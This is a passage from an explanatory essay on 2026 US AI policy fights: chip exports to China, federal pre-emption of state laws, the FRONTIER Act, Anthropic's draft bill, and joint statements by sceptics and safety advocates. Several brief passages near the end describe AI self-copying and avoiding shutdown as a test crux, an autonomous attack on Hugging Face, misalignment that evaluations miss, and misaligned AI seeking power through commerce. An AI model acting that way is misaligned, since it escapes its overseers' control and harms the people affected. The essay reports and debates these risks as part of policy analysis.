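Some prominent supporters of regulation accept much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wants developers to slow down enough to manage the risks, and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

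Safety advocates reply that a slowdown need not be one-sided if each country can check on the other. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were close to building dangerous systems, both could temporarily suspend large training runs while inspectors confirmed that their biggest data centres were idle. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later check what the chips were used for.

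But inspectors would need to know where the chips are, and the United States has struggled to track even the chips its own companies make. More efficient training would also let a cheating government use a smaller, less visible data centre. Verification therefore looks plausible for a short pause at known sites, but much less plausible for a ban lasting decades.

The size of the lead matters because a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A year-long pause by the United States alone would use up a lead of that size. A 30-day test before release would use up much less, because the developer could keep training its next model during the test. Some safety rules, such as a duty to guard models against theft, could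 even protect the lead.

According to Basu, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, says AI companies that want to slow down can do so themselves without making Washington force their competitors to do the same. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. If the United States can't slow down alone because China would overtake it, Anthropic has the same problem with its competitors. A company with a lead can give up part of it by slowing down, but Bostrom thinks leads between developers are only a few months.

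Whether losing the lead to China is a greater risk than an AI accident depends on how likely and how bad each would be. Suppose an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Racing then makes sense only if it lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by more than ten percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of catastrophe. Sceptics who cite China seldom make this comparison.

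The United States and China would both suffer if either lost control of an AI system, so they have some reason to cooperate. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help contain an accident, but it wouldn't limit the AI systems either country builds.

The argument about China is also awkward for sceptics who see AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the benefits to depend on how well companies and governments use AI, so on their view a few months' lead in developing it matters little. The lead matters most if superintelligence is close and gives its first owner lasting power, but people who believe that also have the most reason to fear an accident.

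### The dispute over selling chips

Controls on chip exports are meant to slow China without slowing American developers, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, opposes a complete ban. He argues that a ban would let Chinese companies such as Huawei fill the gap and become stronger competitors abroad, while sales by Nvidia would make Chinese developers depend on American technology. Nvidia would also profit from access to the Chinese AI market, which Huang has estimated at $50 billion.

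Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The next day six senators from both parties introduced a bill that would have required officials to refuse licences for more powerful chips for at least 30 months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called Huang an "arms merchant". About a month later the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best, in return for 25% of the revenue.

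Huang had to defend his position again in December 2026, at congressional hearings about chip smuggling and his relationship with an executive at an Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling. He had previously denied that chips were being diverted to China, but on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules.

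Smuggling shows that the controls leak, which could support either tightening them or giving up on them. It also suggests that the controls are keeping some chips from Chinese developers who want them, since people have little reason to smuggle chips they can easily buy.

China can also resist the dependence on American chips that Huang hopes to create. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that after Washington licensed some H200 sales, the Chinese government restricted them. Beijing can therefore give Huawei a protected market whatever Washington does. Amodei argues that China will build its own chip industry anyway, and that selling it American chips only helps it during the many years this will take. The restrictions support his view of Beijing's intentions, but they also mean that lifting American controls might lead to fewer sales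 than either he or Huang expects.

Some people who agree about AI regulation at home disagree about restricting chip sales to China. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium on AI and warned Congress against rushing into rules it didn't understand. By November he saw a growing consensus for chip restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Bills before Congress would let lawmakers block export licences for advanced chips, much as they can block arms sales, and would require chips to report their location. The Trump administration wants light rules at home in order to beat China, but has approved chip sales to the country.

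The disagreement is partly about what winning means. Huang talks about market share, so he counts a Chinese customer as a gain. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who co-sponsored the 2025 bill, says the United States leads largely because it has more computing power, so for him the same sale gives away part of that lead. Ricketts's view makes more sense if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage.

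Bostrom notes that export controls would probably slow AI progress somewhat, so they too could delay its benefits. When judging export controls, anyone who opposes safety rules because delay leads to deaths should also count the people in China who might die waiting for a cure.

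## State laws and federal pre-emption

One safety law might delay a model by a few weeks, but a developer facing fifty different ones could lose far more time and money. Many sceptics therefore want federal pre-emption, in which Congress displaces state law. Hardly anyone doubts that Congress has this power over AI, but people disagree about which state laws it should displace and what it should put in their place.

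Pre-emption can work as a floor or a ceiling. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a House bill of July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Suppose one state allows only 24 hours and another allows 15 days. If the federal rule is a floor, developers must still meet the 24-hour deadline in the first state, and the 72-hour deadline replaces the 15-day one in the second. If the federal rule is a ceiling, the deadline is 72 hours everywhere and no state can shorten it. Congress could also bar states from setting a deadline and set none itself, which would leave developers with no duty to report.

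### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. At a December 2026 debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he warned that states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting requirements. His example was online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. He thinks small businesses would suffer most, and some would withdraw their services from states where compliance was too hard.

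Sceptics also complain that the strictest large state ends up setting AI rules for the whole country, including for people who can't vote its legislators out. A developer can't cheaply train one model for California and another for Texas, so it will probably follow California's rules in both. Carmakers have long had a similar problem with California's limits on exhaust fumes.

These two complaints partly weaken each other, because a company that follows California's rules everywhere has one set of rules to learn instead of fifty. The difficulty arises when state rules conflict, and the state laws on frontier AI conflict very little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the disclosure rules in New York and Illinois are substantially identical to California's. California and New York also exempt small companies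 from the heaviest duties, so the complaint about small firms applies better to state laws on hiring, lending and health care, which vary more.

### What the counts of state bills measure

CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the total for 2026 at more than 1,500 by June.

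During the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* that about 40% of the supposed AI bills weren't really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirement on AI developers. At those rates, about 70 of the bills in CCIA's count would put specific requirements on developers, as would about eight of the 131 new laws if they had the same mix. Adler himself guesses that no more than 40 or so bills a year matter for frontier AI, and that most of those will fail.

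Adler favours safety rules and Ball dislikes most of them, but they roughly agree on how many of the bills were substantive regulation. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) quotes Ball as saying that only a few dozen of the thousand-odd bills were.

The number of new laws also depends on the definition, and is poor evidence for either side. Goodwin cites a Stanford report that found 150 for 2025, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reaches 276 by including items like state budgets that pay for AI research. Still, sceptics can fairly object that Adler's estimate leaves out laws on companies that merely use AI, and that a single law in California may matter more than a hundred elsewhere.

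CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so raising that much would require about $3.3 trillion of additional output, or nearly 1% of what the United States is likely to produce over the decade. Removing state laws could achieve that only if they were holding AI back a great deal. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Pre-emption would presumably save less if the federal law required its own audits and reports.

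### A moratorium, an executive order and a lawsuit

The first pre-emption proposal Congress considered offered almost nothing in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214 that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the ban covered any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, except those that impose criminal penalties.

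Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, then worked out a revised version, but Blackburn abandoned the deal, as Andrews recounts in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal collapsed.

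House Republican leaders considered trying again that November by attaching pre-emption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). When that failed too, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

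The order achieved less than its supporters hoped. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. By late June the Commerce Department still hadn't published its evaluation of onerous state laws. Jung thinks only Congress can pre-empt state laws broadly, because lawsuits deal with one law at a time and the challenger has to prove that each one is unconstitutional.

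The administration also pressured its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

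In March the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for federal law to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens.

The Justice Department's task force targeted Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required AI developers, and the employers and lenders using their systems, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed the act with reservations, and legislators had postponed it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case and Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. Within days a court blocked the act.

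On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

No court decided whether the original act was constitutional, so the case is a poor guide to how other state laws would fare. Colorado's legislators had wanted to fix the act well before anyone sued, and they replaced it without help from Congress. Sceptics can argue that it still took a federal lawsuit to get rid of a bad law, but the episode is evidence against the claim some of them make that wrong rules tend to stay in force.

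### What Congress offered in return

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan had wanted more oversight of AI, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back the bill.

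Under the draft, frontier developers would have to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to outside audits. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas the state laws cap total penalties at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In exchange, states would lose for three years any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They would keep general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws about what happens after a model's release.

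Bullock thinks this is the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but that Congress should not pass it as written. He likes the federal half because a state has little capacity to supervise AI companies. Under California's law, for example, xAI complies by publishing a cursory safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these frameworks. It would also start building the expertise that the federal government will need if AI becomes a serious threat to national security.

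Bullock objects that the draft would take too much power from the states. No existing pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so its exact scope is unknown, but he expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. Similarly, a state rule about a chatbot's behaviour might be pre-empted if a developer could comply only by changing how it trained the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also override Colorado's new, more business-friendly law.

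He would accept a "one-to-one" trade, in which states give up their laws on frontier audits, disclosure and incident reporting in exchange for stronger federal versions. He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, so broad pre-emption might leave the country with rules written for the models of 2026.

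A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes a similar appeal from advocacy groups in Trahan's state.

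Blackburn and the White House were negotiating a different deal, in which Congress would pre-empt state AI laws in return for online protections for children and creators (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). These protections might win over parents' groups and musicians, but they would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people use AI. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal act by opting in to receive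 incident reports and sue developers.

This is close to the trade Bullock wanted, but it has a weakness. The act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce could raise that threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Congress might then have to amend the act to cover dangerous models below the threshold, and a state that acted sooner could end up in court over whether the act allowed it.

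### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and accept independent evaluation. The Commerce Department would need a judge's approval to block a dangerous model.

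Several safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger rules later. Ketan Ramakrishnan, the law professor who wrote with Ball about regulating companies, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it was the kind of bill that opponents of regulation should be promoting.

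Bullock was kinder and called the draft "pretty reasonable", though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it gives officials almost no power to write detailed rules. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit that power if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic had good reason for such distrust, because the Commerce Department had made it suspend its best models four months earlier. On this point the company is closer to Ball than to many of its usual allies.

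Anthropic had said in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* treats Anthropic's draft federal law as contradicting that statement. The draft contradicts it only if the proposed law is weak, and Anthropic's critics think it is.

Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that pre-emption should be "scalpel-like" and promised to revise the draft. He wanted to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law unless it constrains regulation. Mowshowitz answered that control of Congress was about to change, so safety advocates had no reason to accept that condition.

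### The turn to a floor

He was right about the elections. In November Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and they take control of both chambers in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that makes the federal rules a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so state laws that protect people more would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

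She may still need other Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill. A floor gives her less to offer them, because states could set stricter rules. If California cut its deadline for incident reports to 24 hours, every large developer would have to meet it, so the strictest large state would still set the national standard.

A federal floor also requires someone to decide which laws are more protective. This is easy when two laws differ only in their deadlines. It is harder if a state requires a report within 24 hours only when someone has been hurt, while federal law allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control, because each rule is stricter in one respect. Courts would probably have to decide such cases one by one, and companies would face some of the uncertainty that pre-emption is meant to remove.

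At the December debate, Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, suggested that Congress could get round this by matching the strongest protections in state law and leaving courts to settle direct conflicts. Companies would then have something close to a single national standard, but it would be set at the strictest level, which most sceptics don't want.

There is more agreement about dividing regulation by subject. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Fiefia wants much the same division, but he doesn't want states to be powerless if Congress is slow. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of a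 proposed three-year limit on state laws.

He plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override the core of that bill. Under the November version, the shorter federal deadline for incident reports would replace the bill's 15-day deadline, and Utah could keep any provisions that went further than federal law.

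## Joint papers, debates and tests of disagreement

Obernolte and Trahan began with very different positions but still wrote a bill together. Outside Congress, sceptics and safety advocates have also tried to write together, or at least to identify exactly where they disagree. Some attempts produced a list of measures that both sides signed. Others only clarified the disagreement, and one was mostly an exchange of accusations.

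### Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's policy research team for about two years. He left in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would handle very powerful AI responsibly. He put millions of dollars of his shares at risk by refusing to sign exit papers that contained a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company changed its paperwork after the story got out, and he kept the shares. He and Dean Ball had disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill on large AI models, but when they talked privately they found that they agreed about a good deal else.

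In October 2024, a few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, they published an article in TIME, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They agree that it is uncertain how capable AI will become. The people with the best information work at a few companies that now publish little of their research. A public that doesn't know what those companies are building might pass ill-informed laws or fail to pass a law that was needed. Better information would help to avoid both the bad laws that sceptics usually worry about and the inaction that usually worries safety advocates.

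Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures, any of which could be a legal duty or a voluntary promise.

**Disclosure of new capabilities.** A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in a model, even an unreleased one. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and it could report through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could keep the developer's name secret. The measure addresses Kokotajlo's concern about models that only a company's own staff can use, and it suits Ball because officials would not have to list dangerous capabilities in advance. The company's own safety plan would determine what counts as major, so a company with a vague plan would have little to disclose.

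**Published training goals.** Developers would publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did in some form. Users could then tell whether odd behaviour was a fault or intended, and outsiders could point out mistakes in the documents. Ball and Kokotajlo also argue that people have a democratic right to know which principles an AI system follows once it is part of their economy and government. The proposal appeals both to people who fear misaligned AI and to people who fear that a company or a president might quietly train a model to serve their own interests.

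A safety case is a written argument that a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Under the proposal, developers would publish their safety cases with trade secrets removed, and scientists could criticise them. No regulator would have to approve a safety case, so Ball could support the measure without supporting licensing. Kokotajlo would get public scrutiny, though developers could carry on despite the criticism.

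Legal **whistleblower protection** would cover employees who reported illegal conduct or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo thought the final version of SB 1047 had come "reasonably close to the ideal" on this and suggested starting from its wording, though they still disagreed about the merits of the bill as a whole. This measure also supports the other three, because an employee may be the only person who knows the company has hidden something.

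Nathan Labenz interviewed them both for The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. He liked the proposals but doubted that companies would always follow them in good faith. He still wanted mandatory testing by outsiders, which the article does not propose.

The interview also shows why they took each other seriously. Ball said he could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's warnings about catastrophe, because Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had described life with AI in 2024 so well. Kokotajlo said his worst mistake was to expect AI propaganda and censorship to spread because they were technically possible, forgetting how long people take to start doing what is possible. Ball gives much the same reason for thinking that people exaggerate both the promise of AI and some of its risks.

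Ball and Kokotajlo argued again in an exchange that the podcaster Liv Boeree shared in April 2026. According to Boeree's *Anti-Debate* (2026), they first debated whether government should step in or leave AI to the market and chief executives. They then had to make the strongest case for each other's view, attack their own, and look for a solution that combined the two.

### The essay that began as a search for disagreements

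Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, disagree more with the *AI 2027* team than Ball does with Kokotajlo. In July 2025 Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held the workshop. The three tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't.

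Carlini then drafted a joint essay from his conversations with both teams. Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

Several of these concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can do, but faster and more cheaply. They all expect AI to remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, because when AI automates one part of a job, people move to the parts it can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI within ten years, but they accept that if it did arrive by then, the results would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each two to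 four years later than his estimate when they published *AI 2027* that April.

The two teams agree on policy to a surprising extent:

- Governments should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should examine models during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have more legal protection.
- Governments should hire people who understand AI, and help to evaluate models that could affect national security.
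- Nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.

On audits, they go further than Ball and Kokotajlo did a year earlier. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want governments to watch for rapid, secret AI progress inside companies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such progress would lead to superintelligence, but they think the public should know about it anyway.

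The main remaining dispute is about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. AI companies can adopt their own tools as soon as the tools work, with little regulation to slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Their example is the self-driving car, which took over two decades to develop because engineers had to test each improvement safely on real roads before expanding the tests.

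The AI Futures team answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so progress may be slow because today's AI learns inefficiently from experience. This is a good reply about driving, but it works less well for a medical trial that measures five-year survival, which takes five years however clever the researcher is. A model doesn't need a medical trial to become very good at programming or hacking, however, so Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks are a stronger argument against sudden economic growth than against the sudden appearance of dangerous capabilities. The two concede that if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement, their own thesis is more likely to be wrong.

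### What 2026 has tested

The joint essay's forecasts mostly concern 2027 to 2029, but events have already tested some of them. The two teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match the best human experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with features OpenAI had designed. The forecast looks good, but both teams made it, so it can't show which of them understands AI better. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that high scores would not mean AI could do the corresponding jobs.

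They also agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and this forecast looks more doubtful. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many had proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Whether mathematics counts as science and how independently the model worked are debatable, but the forecast had more than two years left in which it could still fail.

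The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI took days to notice, also counts against the claim that AI before strong AGI would mostly be a tool, unable to operate autonomously for long. However, it supports the view, shared by both teams, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss. Their forecast about an everyday task can't be tested yet. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

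### An experiment in changing minds

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration because he was tired of scholars talking past each other. As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* explains, opponents identify exactly where they disagree, decide in advance what evidence would settle the dispute, gather it jointly, and publish the result whoever turns out to be right.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a version of this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the unworried were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks the participants read,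 argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, gives these median figures:

| | Unworried group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
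| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

After all that work the groups had hardly converged, and many participants said that what movement there was had not come from the arguments. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason, because each group could summarise the other's case well. (A reader of the results did notice that the unworried group's summary left out the first point on the worried group's own list, which was that human survival requires many things to go right.)

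The table also shows that both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work this century. They disagreed about what would happen next, so different expectations of AI's abilities don't explain the gap between them. The unworried participants started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups' forecasts differed by only ten percentage points when they covered a thousand years and used a broader definition of harm.

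The organisers also asked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The unworried participants said such a demonstration would affect them far more than theory had. The worried ones said they would relax somewhat if several more years passed without one. Yet the organisers expected the answer to one of their top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

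A hypothetical example helps show why even a good crux does so little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20%, and would raise it to 26% if testers found such abilities and lower it to 16% if they didn't. An unworried person at 0.12% might go up to 2% or down to 0.08%. A positive finding would raise both estimates but widen the gap between them from about 20 points to 24. A negative finding would lower both estimates and still leave a gap of about 16 points.

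The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about AI alignment research, while the unworried group's were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. So an answer that changed one group's views often wouldn't change the other's. The much-debated question of AI's effect on the economy in the next few years was not a strong crux for either group.

Adversarial collaborations often end without anyone changing their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The AI study had a further difficulty, because its participants could agree on what evidence would matter but had to wait for future events to provide it.

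The study was about risk and did not cover which rules the participants would accept, but the two questions are connected. In the earlier break-even calculation, a year's delay had to cut the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points. If existential catastrophe means extinction, someone who puts the risk at 0.12% would need the delay to remove more than half of it, while someone at 20% would need it to remove only about one part in 290. They could disagree about a pause and still both accept a duty to publish test results, which causes very little delay.

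### An interview, a debate and an exchange of emails

Rob Wiblin's interview of Ball in September 2025 probably set out one sceptic's views more fully than any other exchange, though it wasn't a debate and produced no joint statement. Wiblin, who is much more worried than Ball, kept asking him at exactly what point in the usual account of an AI takeover he stopped believing it.

Ball also told 80,000 Hours that he doubts anyone will solve the alignment problem as such, but that he expects a misaligned AI would seek power through commerce. He said a world where that happened would be very hard to tell apart from one in which researchers had solved alignment, which complicates the search for cruxes. If he is right, years of profitable and well-behaved AI shouldn't do much to reassure a safety advocate or to make Ball more confident in his own explanation.

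Two months later Ball debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In October 2025 the institute had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* gives the full transcript.

Tegmark soon moved away from the wording of the ban. He said a law need not define superintelligence and could instead require a company to show independent experts that its system would not cause specified harms, much as a drug company must. Ball called this a licensing system. He said that testing a drug or a jet engine means checking fairly specific claims, but that a general-purpose model has no such limits, so its regulator would have enormous authority. He expected unions and threatened industries to use that authority to block models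 that were safe but unwelcome.

Ball conceded that suing a company is useless after an extinction and a poor remedy for most very large disasters. He also said he might support guarantees about how companies test their models, depending on the details. Tegmark conceded that learning from accidents had worked well for cars and fire, and would work for most AI too. He said he would be very happy to start with one light rule requiring companies to make a good quantitative case that their systems would not overthrow the American government.

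Ball imagined the Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He said he would oppose such a law but wouldn't worry about the results, because the justices would vote nine to nothing that the model was safe. He worried instead about a panel that could also consider jobs. By the end they were discussing almost the same narrow rule, but neither took the obvious next step of asking whether a statute could stop the rule from expanding.

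Shapira thought the disagreement came down to the probability of doom. Tegmark put it above 90% if there was no regulation, and Ball put it at around 0.01%. (Shapira quoted Ball's figure as 0.1%.) Shapira predicted that their policies would look very similar if they could agree on a figure like 25% or 40%. He is partly right, since at 25% Ball could hardly say that the evidence didn't justify the cost. But Ball's opinion of regulators does not depend on that number. His own worst fear is tyranny, which he thinks licensing would make more likely, so at 25% he would have to weigh the risk of tyranny against the risk of doom.

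A year and a half earlier, in June 2024, Clara Collier had published a gentler exchange, her emails with Jason Crawford, the progress writer who had urged techno-optimists to take AI risk seriously. Collier edits Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* is largely about how to think about the future. Crawford says progress writers often refuse to put a probability on doom because there are too many unknowns. Collier doesn't trust the numbers either, but she replies that calling the question unknowable is itself a very strong claim.

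On AI policy, Crawford supported thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, company plans for handling more dangerous models, and better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposed requiring an agency's approval to release AI systems, or a licence for chips or training runs. Collier had no fixed position on these measures. She thought a competent regulator could be good for an industry, as in aviation, but she also called the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake and could imagine her own side repeating it.

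Collier and Crawford's best example of agreement came from outside AI. Both wanted more work on a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, and neither had to accept the other's reasons to support funding it. Collier's friends cared about engineered pandemics, while Crawford also looked forward to the end of ordinary respiratory disease.

### What the productive exchanges had in common

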